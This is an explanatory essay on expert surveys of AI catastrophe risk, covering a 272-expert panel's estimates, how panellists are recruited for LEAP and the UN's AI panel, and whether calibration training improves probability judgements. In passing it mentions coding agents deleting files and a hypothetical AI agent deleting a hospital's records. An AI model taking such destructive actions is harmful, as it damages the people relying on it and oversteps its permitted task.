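With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12%. Inequality and unemployment was at 11%, as was power centralisation. Panellists thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. The figure for environmental harm comes from the smallest group, the 34 people who claimed to know that risk. Saeri and colleagues treat 10% as a reference level for comparing risks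 and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

The chance of catastrophe fell most, by 8 to 10 percentage points, for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics and misalignment. Policy may work best against these four risks, but experts may also have believed that work on them was already under way, and a risk that starts higher has further to fall. The answers don't show which explanation is right.

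### What counts as a catastrophe

The study counts a loss of $100 billion or a global loss of privacy as a catastrophe, even if nobody dies. Some panellists used a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently because they had spread the $100 billion over five years. One wrote that AI-enabled financial scams were already catastrophic by that measure. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the total would reach the catastrophic level even in an otherwise flourishing society.

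So the result for the 18 risks combines mass death with large but familiar economic losses. Nobody can separate the two, because each expert gave one set of percentages per risk, covering all ten types of harm.

It is also unclear whether the experts were estimating the harm that AI adds or all harm in which AI plays a part. Vasco Grilo raised this question in a comment on Slattery's post *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) and suggested that AI may become associated with every risk as people build it into practically everything. One panellist had the same difficulty with a statistical formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Compared with a perfect test, the formula leads to deaths, but the realistic alternative may be an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance doesn't cover.

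Readers also cannot add the probabilities together, as the researchers warn in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all 18 were different names for the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10%. The panel did not estimate this overall chance.

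Saeri and colleagues chose AI risk specialists because generalist forecasters would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that these specialists have no record of accurate forecasting and may be less well calibrated than people who do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for worse catastrophes. One tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The stricter definition must explain part of the gap, but we don't know how much.

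The paper also argues that many risk-governance frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The frameworks it cites are for dams, for which engineers have a long record of past failures. The panel's 10% is an average of personal beliefs about events that mostly have no such record. That estimate is a good reason to study these risks more closely, but it can't show that they exceed a limit meant for dams.

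AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer or have rights, fitted the survey worst. None of the ten types of harm included harm to AI systems, so the team told experts to adapt the definitions for human and civil rights, which experts found difficult. One was more than 99.999% sure that the risk wasn't real, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, the suffering might be far worse than all the suffering caused by factory farming so far. Saeri and colleagues leave AI welfare out of their charts and caution that its low ratings don't mean experts think it unimportant. They still count it when they report that all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

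### Where the experts agreed

Panellists also rated seven groups, such as AI developers and AI users, from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. AI users and the wider public had a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors, such as governments and standards bodies, had a median responsibility of 4 or 5 for most risks. One panellist would not rate governance actors that high, arguing that they are responsible for AI risks only in the way that judges are responsible for crime.

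The panel considered information, national security and finance the most vulnerable of 14 economic sectors. The team took the sectors from the North American Industry Classification System and merged some, including farming, mining, construction and manufacturing, which became one sector. The panel rated this combined sector less vulnerable than most. A panellist from a country where most people farm had no way to rate farming separately.

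For the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and that a minimum share were exactly on it. That share is more than 60% in the paper but more than 50% in the supplement, and the chart captions mention only the 90% condition. This difference can change whether a result counts as consensus. Suppose that out of 100 experts, five answer 2, 15 answer 3, 55 answer 4 and 25 answer 5. The median is 4, with 95% of answers within one point of it and 55% exactly on it, so the panel has a consensus by the supplement's rule but not by the paper's.

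Agreement was much more common at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median vulnerability was 5, compared with 14% where it was 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. They are probably right, but the consensus rule produces some of this pattern. The median can be 5 only if about half the panel answers 5, which comes close to meeting the rule's second condition automatically. A median of 3 doesn't require as many experts to give the same answer. If 30 experts answer 2, 40 answer 3 and 30 answer 4, everyone is within one point of the median, yet the panel fails both versions of the rule. The scale also stops at 5, which hides any disagreement about how extreme the vulnerability is.

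The team set no consensus rule for the severity of risks because each expert had given a spread of probabilities instead of a single rating. Experts differed most sharply over how much probability to put on a catastrophe. The severity figures for the 18 risks are therefore averages of conflicting estimates and do not represent a consensus.

### A second ranking

The survey also asked every panellist to pick up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they claimed to know the subject. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the leading concern was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

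Weapons and power centralisation ranked similarly for severity and as top concerns, but overreliance and unsafe use came 20th for severity and eighth as a top concern. Only the 111 panellists who said they knew about overreliance rated its severity, while all 272 could choose it as a top concern. Perhaps those outside the field had been reading alarming news stories. The severity scale may also have missed what worried people. One panellist described a gradual loss of human judgement that becomes very hard to reverse, which is difficult to measure in deaths or dollars by 2030. The study's data are public, so anyone could check whether the 111 also picked overreliance less often than the rest.

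### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues recruited experts by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public self-nomination form, and approaching people through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, where 826 invitations led to 163 completed surveys (20%). The other 109 or so panellists seem to have come through the form and the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw those calls without responding. As the paper acknowledges, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than their colleagues. They may also worry most about the risks they work on, which are the ones they rated.

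Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI lab or a policy think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Most had both. These criteria selected people who work on AI risk but didn't test how well they judge it. Panellists decided for themselves which of the 24 risks they knew about, and on average they chose more than eight. Of the 272 panellists, 214 completed all three rounds.

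The panel included staff from the Korean and UK AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial companies, according to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. But most members were researchers. Of the 227 people whose type of employer appears in the supplement, 44.9% worked at universities, 23.8% at other research organisations, 5.3% in government and 4.0% at leading AI companies. About 68% of the panel were men. The supplement does not list academic disciplines, so we can't tell how many panellists were engineers, lawyers or social scientists.

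The panellists came from 37 countries, but most were from two regions. The supplement gives a region for 211 of them:

| Region | Share of the 211 | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 43.1% | 91 |
| Europe | 36.0% | 76 |
| Asia | 8.1% | 17 |
| Oceania | 7.1% | 15 |
| Middle East | 2.8% | 6 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.4% | 3 |
| Africa | 0.9% | 2 |
| Other | 0.5% | 1 |

Oceania had almost as many panellists as Asia, whose population is about a hundred times larger. This is probably because part of the team works in Queensland and recruited through its own contacts. North America and Europe would still make up 61% of the panel even if all 61 people without a listed region lived elsewhere.

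The survey was probably available only in English. Saeri and colleagues describe its design in detail but mention no translation, and all the definitions and comments they published are in English. If so, an expert who works in Portuguese or Hindi had to read the definitions, follow other people's arguments and try to persuade them, all in English.

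## How are specialists chosen for a panel?

A panel's makeup usually reflects how its organisers looked for people, and every search starts from some idea of what an expert is. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the 272-expert study, defined experts as people with "substantial knowledge, professional experience, or research contributions" concerning AI harms. LEAP, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead targets the prominent people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). That definition is good for finding out what governments are likely to hear, but influential people can be wrong.

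Organisers have six main ways of deciding who qualifies, and most panels combine several:

| Way of choosing | What organisers look at | Who is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials and citations | Degrees, publications, how often others cite them | Younger researchers, and practitioners who don't publish |
| Years in a role | Work history | Newcomers, including some who know the latest systems best |
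| Peer nomination | Colleagues' recommendations | People outside the nominators' circle |
| Self-declared expertise | The candidate's own word | People who underrate themselves |
| Open application | A form and a CV | People who never hear of the call or have no time to apply |
| Tested accuracy | Answers to questions that organisers can check | People whose knowledge the questions don't cover |

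### Do credentials and reputation predict accuracy?

*Expert Status and Performance* (2011) tested this on 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, the experts introduced themselves, then privately rated from 0 to 10 how well each person, including themselves, would answer factual questions in their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed them and answered again.

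The experts largely agreed about who would do well. Across all the workshops, the correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement was high even in workshops where most participants had just met and had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. The ratings also rose with years of experience in every workshop.

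But these ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the final round, the correlation between an expert's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12 across the workshops, and none of the six results was statistically significant. Five were negative, meaning that higher-rated experts made smaller errors, and the average was about −0.2, so reputation may have helped a little. If that average is right, reputation accounts for about 4% of the differences in accuracy. The workshops were too small to rule out a modest link, but organisers who relied on reputation to pick the most accurate expert would often have chosen someone else.

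The same study found that the group's average usually did at least as well as its highest-rated member. That comparison favours the group, because it uses the group's average from after the discussion but the individual's answers from before it.

*Quantifying scientific uncertainty from expert judgement elicitation* (Aspinall and Cooke, 2013) also found a poor match between peer rankings and performance, according to Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* (2018). Colson and Cooke examined 33 elicitations in which established specialists had answered test questions. They scored each expert from 0 to 1 on how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. For example, an expert who gives 90% ranges for ten quantities and misses three true values would score roughly 0.07, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly or worse about 7% of the time.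 Only 87 of 320 experts scored above 0.05. Credentials don't guarantee good probabilities, although these studies can't show whether people without credentials would have done better.

Citation counts have a mixed record. *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes* (Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, 2008) used seven panels on the consequences of nuclear accidents and weighted each expert by the number of papers by other panel members that cited them. This beat equal weighting in most of the panels, but on the early health effects panel it scored 0.002, compared with 0.09 for equal weighting.

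Cooke and colleagues also tried dropping the experts whom no other panel member had cited. On the early health panel, dropping the one such expert cut the score of the best combination of experts from 0.39 to 0.02. On two other panels, dropping three uncited experts made no difference to the best combination. Citation counts also favour older scientists, who have had more time to publish. The organisers had already picked all these experts partly for their publications, so the study compares well-published people with one another. Publications may still help organisers tell who knows a subject and who doesn't.

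The Great Barrier Reef study supports using publications in this way. Hemming and colleagues found that the 54 participants with at least one publication were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 with none. They found no clear difference in first-round performance by title, age, nationality or type of employer. How people were recruited (through an advertisement, a conference, a recommendation or professional contacts) also made no clear difference, although some of these groups were very small.

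Skill with numbers may predict a specialist's accuracy better than credentials or experience. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants judged whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the work. Their accuracy had no detectable link with education, publications or experience, but it correlated moderately with numeracy and with their own ratings of their statistical expertise. The more accurate participants were also more likely to point out that a claim lay outside their field.

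Specialists may be less accurate about their own subject than about related ones. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts about studies in their specialty with their forecasts about other cancer studies. Researchers put the chance of success at 75% or more in 63% of forecasts within their specialty and 51% of forecasts outside it. Their forecasts within their specialty were slightly less accurate, though the difference may be due to chance. They seem to have been too optimistic about their own area, whereas AI risk specialists may worry too much about theirs.

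Experience improves judgement when people quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* found that specialists with longer careers were more accurate, or at least more consistent, when grading a medicinal fruit by features such as size and colour. Some work on AI failures offers similarly quick feedback. An engineer who investigates why coding agents delete files soon finds out whether a diagnosis was correct, but a researcher who estimates the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 may wait years.

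Organisers would therefore do well to use credentials as a minimum requirement and test accuracy separately. Experts may object to such tests less than organisers fear. In the Australian and New Zealand workshops, only one of 124 participants refused to let the organisers use their estimates.

### LEAP: choosing prominent people

Murphy and colleagues built LEAP's sampling frame, the list of people to invite, from four communities:

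- **Computer scientists:** the 200 most-cited authors of AI papers published since 2012, 100 highly cited people at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two major conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.
- **Economists:** highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and past and present members of the US Economic Experts Panel.
- **Industry staff:** contributors to leading AI models, and randomly chosen technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
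- **Policy researchers:** up to five randomly chosen people from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them.

The team also invited people from *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. When it needed more respondents, it extended most of these lists.

A total of 339 experts answered at least one of LEAP's first three surveys. Policy researchers took part at the highest rate, 11% (96 of the 881 on the extended list), compared with about 8.5% for both computer scientists and economists and only 3.5% for industry staff, even though LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys.

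The people who answered the first survey differed from the original list in several ways:

| Characteristic | Original list | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 |

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and work to where they will do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI catastrophes. Murphy and colleagues applied the label to anyone whose work focused on AI safety or existential risk. The doubling may therefore have occurred simply because people who work on AI risk are keener to answer questions about AI's future. When the team reduced these respondents' weight to match their share of the original list, the overall results hardly changed.

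The shortage of lab staff would matter more for a panel on failure modes, because people inside AI companies can see how systems fail before release. Reweighting the panel's answers can't add an incident known only to an engineer who didn't take part. Lab staff who do join may still hold back. Several LEAP members skip certain questions because they have inside information.

Most of the geographical imbalance was already in the original list. North America made up 60% of that list, Europe 23%, Asia 14%, and Africa, Latin America and Oceania together 3%. Even if everyone had responded, the respondents would have had the same shares. The imbalance is unsurprising given sources such as the US Economic Experts Panel, and a team that wanted a different balance would have to start from different lists.

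### How snowball recruitment reproduces a network

In snowball recruitment, panel members suggest others to join. It is cheap and finds specialists who are missing from public lists, but members mostly suggest people they know.

Suppose 80 of a panel's first 100 members work in North America or Europe and give 95% of their nominations to people in the same two regions. The other 20 give half their nominations to people in those regions, because the best-known specialists in the field work there. The two regions' share of nominees is then 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86%. If those nominees nominate others in the same pattern, the share rises to about 89% in the next round. This can happen without any prejudice. A specialist whom no panellist knows won't be nominated, however many rounds the organisers run.

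LEAP tried to limit the bias toward like-minded referrals by asking people to name two candidates they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, with room to add more. These referrals led to 172 further invitations. Referred candidates had to fit one of the panel's other recruitment categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations, or more than 300 if they were PhD students or postgraduate researchers. Only seven of those who enrolled did not meet these criteria.

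Other organisers should copy the practice of asking for opponents because it brings in different opinions. However, two people who disagree about AI at the same conferences may still share a country and discipline and have read the same work. The citation rule also favours academics over people who deal with AI failures at work. Organisers could ask each panellist for a candidate from another region, or for someone who handles complaints about AI systems, and waive the citation rule for these candidates.

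Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. A panel recruited through friends of friends may agree more readily, but this is not evidence that it will perform better. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* reports that more diverse panels were better calibrated when their members gave probabilities, but diversity made the results worse when they gave only best guesses. A few wildly wrong guesses can ruin an average, so organisers who widen their recruitment should ask for ranges as well as best guesses.

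### The UN panel: choosing from an open call

The United Nations used an open call to find candidates for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel writes yearly assessments of existing research and is not asked to estimate probabilities, so it is not an elicitation panel, but choosing its members posed the same problem. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. About one applicant in 65 was chosen for the 40 places.

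The UN assessed candidates on their expertise in AI and related fields. It also considered the mix of disciplines, regional and gender balance, the inclusion of developing countries, and government nominations. No more than two members could have the same nationality. The 19 women and 21 men selected come from all five UN regions. The UN lists these criteria but doesn't say how much each one counted, so an unsuccessful applicant can't tell whether they lacked expertise or came from a country with stronger candidates.

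The rules greatly changed the outcome. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to a list of nationalities published by IISD, a sustainable development think tank. Three are from the United States or Canada and eight are from Africa, whereas the 272-expert panel had far more North Americans than Africans.

The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (the United States and Paraguay), with 2 abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The United States objected more to the panel's existence than to its members, and its representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading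 state-owned bank. Ukraine could not reject that expert alone because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together.

Governments disagreed about their role in choosing members of the UN's AI panel. Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted the panel to be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, which helps readers judge possible bias but doesn't remove it.

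An open call can reach people the organisers don't know, and a limit on each nationality stops one country from taking most of the places. Neither step tests judgement, so if the UN panel ever had to estimate how likely a failure mode is, its members would need the same tests as anyone else.

### When to add forecasters and practitioners

Generalist forecasters are most useful when a question has a fixed date and a clear outcome, such as whether an AI agent will delete a hospital's records before 2028. A specialist may know how the deletion could happen, while a good forecaster is practised at asking how often similar things have happened. LEAP recruited 60 superforecasters to answer the same questions as its experts. The superforecasters were paid half as much as the experts and spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with the experts' 44.

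LEAP's superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, though the superforecasters expected slightly less AI progress. In GovAI's study of computer worms, it was the other way round. Most superforecasters earned the title by forecasting geopolitical questions, so their record is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting AI. It makes sense to report the two groups separately, as LEAP does, so readers can see where they differ.

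Forecasters are less useful for naming failure modes, but practitioners and people affected by AI can often help. A nurse may know that staff ignore an AI system's warnings because it gives too many, and a benefits adviser may see the same wrongful refusal every week, though no one has written a paper about it. The usual entry rules tend to exclude such people. For example, a hospital records manager who had spent a month repairing damage done by an AI agent would probably not have qualified for the 272-expert panel.

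Practitioners don't have to rate every risk to be useful. They can name failures in the open round, check whether the questions describe their workplace correctly, and explain local facts during feedback. They can leave estimates of worldwide probability to others if they have no basis for making them.

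## Can experts be trained to give better probabilities?

Organisers who can't find specialists with a good forecasting record can try to train the specialists they have. In calibration training, people answer questions, say how sure they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. In experiments, a little training often helps, mostly by making people less sure of themselves. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a practical guide to decision making, goes further and compares calibration to physical fitness, which people build through habit, feedback and repetition.

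### What the training contains

One commercial course, from Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) describes its contents. Trainees answer true-or-false questions, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. They also give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true value of a quantity, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test they see the correct answers and their own results. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true value five times out of ten learns that the ranges are far too narrow.

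The course also teaches trainees to check an answer before giving it. One check is an imaginary bet. A trainee who says they are 90% sure of an answer chooses between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 90% sure and should lower the figure until the two bets look equally good. Another check is to assume that the answer is wrong and explain why. When giving a range, trainees start with a very wide one and then narrow it.

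Other courses spend more time on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened. If 1,000 hospitals used AI agents last year and three lost patient records, an expert would start near 0.3% for any one hospital and adjust for what is unusual about it.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast of an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and a 60% forecast of the same event scores 0.36. If the event does happen, the two forecasts score 0.01 and 0.16. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 in either case. Some studies also add the squared difference for the probability that the event won't happen, which doubles every score.

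Experts get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Lower scores are better, and an expert who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

The Brier score also rewards discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. Suppose 50 of 100 AI systems will fail a safety test. An expert who gives every system a 50% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but can't tell us which ones will fail, and scores 0.25. A second expert gives 80% to 50 systems, of which 40 fail, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 fail. This expert is equally well calibrated but discriminates better, and so gets a better score of 0.16.

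### Does training help on similar questions?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. People seem to learn one useful fact, that they are too sure of themselves, and further practice adds little.

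The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments run for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or no training. The training took an hour or less and covered base rates, averaging, updating on new evidence and common biases. Volunteers then forecast events such as a Russian missile test, choosing from 100 to 150 questions a year. The trained groups' Brier scores were better by about 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in the four years. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which justifies an hour of training but is too small to make a poor forecaster good.

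The comparison covered only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, so it offers little evidence about those who lost interest. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) linked the better calibration to lower overconfidence. Base rates seem to have been the most useful lesson. Trained forecasters who said they had used comparable past cases were more accurate, while those who cited the lessons on political reasoning were not. But forecasters chose which lessons to cite, so the better ones may simply have preferred base rates.

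The kind of feedback also matters. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, found that showing people their calibration improved it over four sessions of 55 forecasts. Sieck and Arkes asked people to predict prospective jurors' views on assisted suicide. In two experiments, showing them the right answers or their calibration did not reduce their overconfidence. In a third, only a stronger form of calibration feedback worked, so organisers can't assume that simply showing experts their results will be enough.

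### Does it carry over to another subject?

Organisers can't train experts on AI disasters that haven't happened, so training on other subjects has to carry over. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) report a more encouraging result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of general training modestly improved the students' calibration and Brier scores. The researchers call the study exploratory, and football, unlike AI disasters, produces clear results every week.

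Kelly and Mandel tested people more like the specialists on a risk panel. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts answered questions about city populations before and after taking the Hubbard course. Their 90% ranges improved greatly, with an average improvement slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes (*d* = 1.05).

However, the analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions before the course and more so after it. Those who improved most on ranges were no more likely than the others to improve on these questions, although both tests covered the same subject.

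Across the two tests, the analysts' average overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to one, but this average combines two errors that cancelled out. After the course, the analysts were still overconfident by more than 10 points on ranges and were underconfident by more than 10 points on true-or-false questions. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence generally instead of teaching analysts to judge when they were likely to be right. The study had no untrained group, so some of the change may have come from taking the tests twice. But practice alone would not easily explain why the analysts became less confident on both tests, and the course covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence.

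The format of an AI panel's training questions therefore matters as much as their subject. A panel that will estimate the probability of events should practise giving probabilities for events, and one that will estimate quantities, such as numbers of attackers or financial losses, should practise giving ranges.

### Does it last?

In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 people three to twelve months after their training. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and eight people who studied probability judgement, including themselves. Everyone answered 500 general-knowledge questions.

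| Group | Answers correct | Average confidence minus answers correct | Answers marked "100% certain" | Share of "certain" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.4% | +5.7 points | 22.4% | 85% |
| Trained | 66.7% | −2.9 points | 9.6% | 96% |
| Researchers | 75.0% | −6.8 points | 7.7% | 97% |

The trained group was the best calibrated, and its average squared gap between confidence and results was about half the untrained group's. The researchers had become so wary of overconfidence that all eight were underconfident, and they were no better calibrated than the untrained group.

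Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn against reading too much into the trained group's success. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The test was about as hard as the questions the trained group had practised on, so their usual confidence suited it. When questions became easier and the share of correct answers rose by 10 points, the trained group's confidence rose by only about 3 points, so they adjusted to difficulty no better than the untrained group. They might have done badly on a much harder test, and predicting AI failures is probably harder than comparing the populations of Las Vegas and Miami.

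In the Good Judgment Project, the trained groups were still ahead at the end of each nine-month tournament. They kept forecasting and could see their scores throughout, so this shows that training lasts when people keep using it. Kelly and Mandel's analysts mostly took their second test within five days, so their results don't show whether training lasts a year. A panel that meets once a year would do well to repeat the training each time.

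### Rare disasters

Training works by letting people compare their probabilities with what happened. For catastrophic AI failures, there is almost nothing to compare.

Even if many outcomes were available, errors in small probabilities would barely affect the Brier score. On average, misstating a probability adds the square of the error to the score. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and an expert says 1%, the estimate is ten times too high. That error could change a government's whole budget for the problem, but the average penalty is only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Saying 90% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.04, about 500 times as much. Training that aims to improve Brier scores therefore gives people little reason to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

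Waiting for results doesn't help much either. If an expert gives 100 independent disasters a 1% chance each and is right, there is a 37% chance that none will happen. If the true chance is 0.1% each, there is a 90% chance that none will happen. Seeing no disasters across all 100 questions is therefore only weak evidence that the expert's estimates were too high, since that result is only about two and a half times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%.

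AI disasters are also unlikely to be independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that assessors who don't learn the outcomes as they go along can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on the power grid in each of 20 countries. If all 20 attacks depend on whether one model leaks, there will probably be either none or 20, not the two that a calibration chart would lead us to expect, and the chart would make a reasonable expert look poorly calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That goes too far for questions that resolve every month, but it is a serious objection to calibration training for catastrophes.

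People learn most easily to be less confident, but this could do harm when they estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe. On a true-or-false question, being less confident means moving towards 50%. An expert who does the same with a 1% chance of catastrophe might raise it to 5%, making the expected damage five times as large without any new evidence. Base rates are a better guide, but experts disagree about which past events resemble an AI catastrophe.

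Training can still help with parts of the problem. Experts can practise estimating how often criminals attempt attacks, how quickly companies install security updates, or how many AI agents have administrator access. Better estimates of these quantities improve a model of the disaster, though the final step to the disaster itself remains untested.

### Do people from different countries judge probabilities differently?

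Training, if it works, could suit some members of an international panel better than others. The psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed in the 1960s that Asian students in the United States gave different probabilities from other students. *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking* (1978) found that British students gave less extreme probabilities than Asian students on general-knowledge questions and were better calibrated. *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking* (Wright and Phillips, 1980) reported that these differences between people raised in British and Asian cultures outweighed any effect of occupation, religion or sex.

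Calibration is only part of accuracy. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, tested 62 people in China, 44 in the United States and 92 in Japan, mostly students. The Chinese group was overconfident by a median of 13 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Americans and 8 for the Japanese. But the Chinese group was better than the American one at discrimination, giving noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. These strengths and weaknesses balanced out, and the three groups' Brier scores, which measure overall accuracy, did not differ significantly. A panel that judged its members on calibration alone would therefore mark down the Chinese group even though its overall accuracy was not significantly worse.

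Yates and colleagues also asked Chinese and American students for ranges that should miss the true value only 2% of the time. For quantities not yet known, such as the temperature a few days later, the Chinese students' ranges missed 53% of the time and the Americans' 41%. Both groups missed so much more often than 2% of the time that the difference between them seems secondary.

What explains the national differences? Knowledge doesn't seem to be the answer in this study, because the Chinese and American groups answered the same 29 questions and got similar shares right. Yates and colleagues point out that some of the earlier British and Asian comparisons may not have been so well matched. If the questions were harder for the Asian students, that alone would have made them look more overconfident. Language is not an obvious explanation, since the earlier researchers found the same gap whether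 they asked in English or in people's own languages. (How well words like "likely" survive translation is a separate problem.)

Familiarity with numerical probability is a more plausible explanation. *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking* raises the possibility that the Asian students dealt with uncertainty in ways that neither the verbal nor the numerical answers captured. Yates and colleagues suggest that technologically oriented societies may demand more numerical precision, which would fit Japan's similarity to the United States. *Probability judgment accuracy for general knowledge* found that people in Turkey, like those in China, showed better discrimination but worse calibration than people in the United States, which counts against a simple contrast between Asia and the West. The pattern also held whether people answered with percentages, odds or pie diagrams, so discomfort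 with percentages can't fully explain it.

Cultural differences in overconfidence seem to depend mostly on the test. *The Cultural Differences in Overconfidence* (Ye, Liu and Xu, 2018) reviews studies comparing people from East Asia and the West. East Asians were consistently more overconfident on general-knowledge questions, but when the questions described realistic situations, Westerners were more overconfident or there was no significant difference. Nationality is therefore a poor basis for adjusting anyone's estimate. Most of these studies also tested students, decades ago, and none shows how AI specialists from the same countries would do today. Organisers should score each panellist individually, using practice questions drawn from several regions.

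### Have AI risk panels trained their experts?

No AI risk panel published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report giving its experts calibration training. Saeri and colleagues' 272-expert study doesn't appear to have done so, and neither do SaferAI's cybercrime studies. Murray and colleagues' Cybench pilot began with an introduction and a short warm-up discussion, then went straight to the estimates. Their later method relies on the IDEA protocol's four-step questions to reduce overconfidence. These questions may help, but experts don't learn from them how accurate their estimates are.

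The "recalibration" step in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) is a Delphi-style discussion meant to reduce extreme differences between assessors' estimates. It does not include practice with scored answers, although the name might suggest it.

Organisers may leave training out because they don't want to ask experts for another hour, especially since Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI development and a particular area of risk. But an hour adds little work for experts who are already writing 50 sets of estimates, as those in the ransomware study did.

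A large panel could also show whether the hour of training helps AI specialists with questions about AI, which nobody seems to have tested. Organisers could randomly choose half the experts for training before the first round, ask everyone the same 30 questions about AI events due within a year, and compare the two halves' Brier scores.

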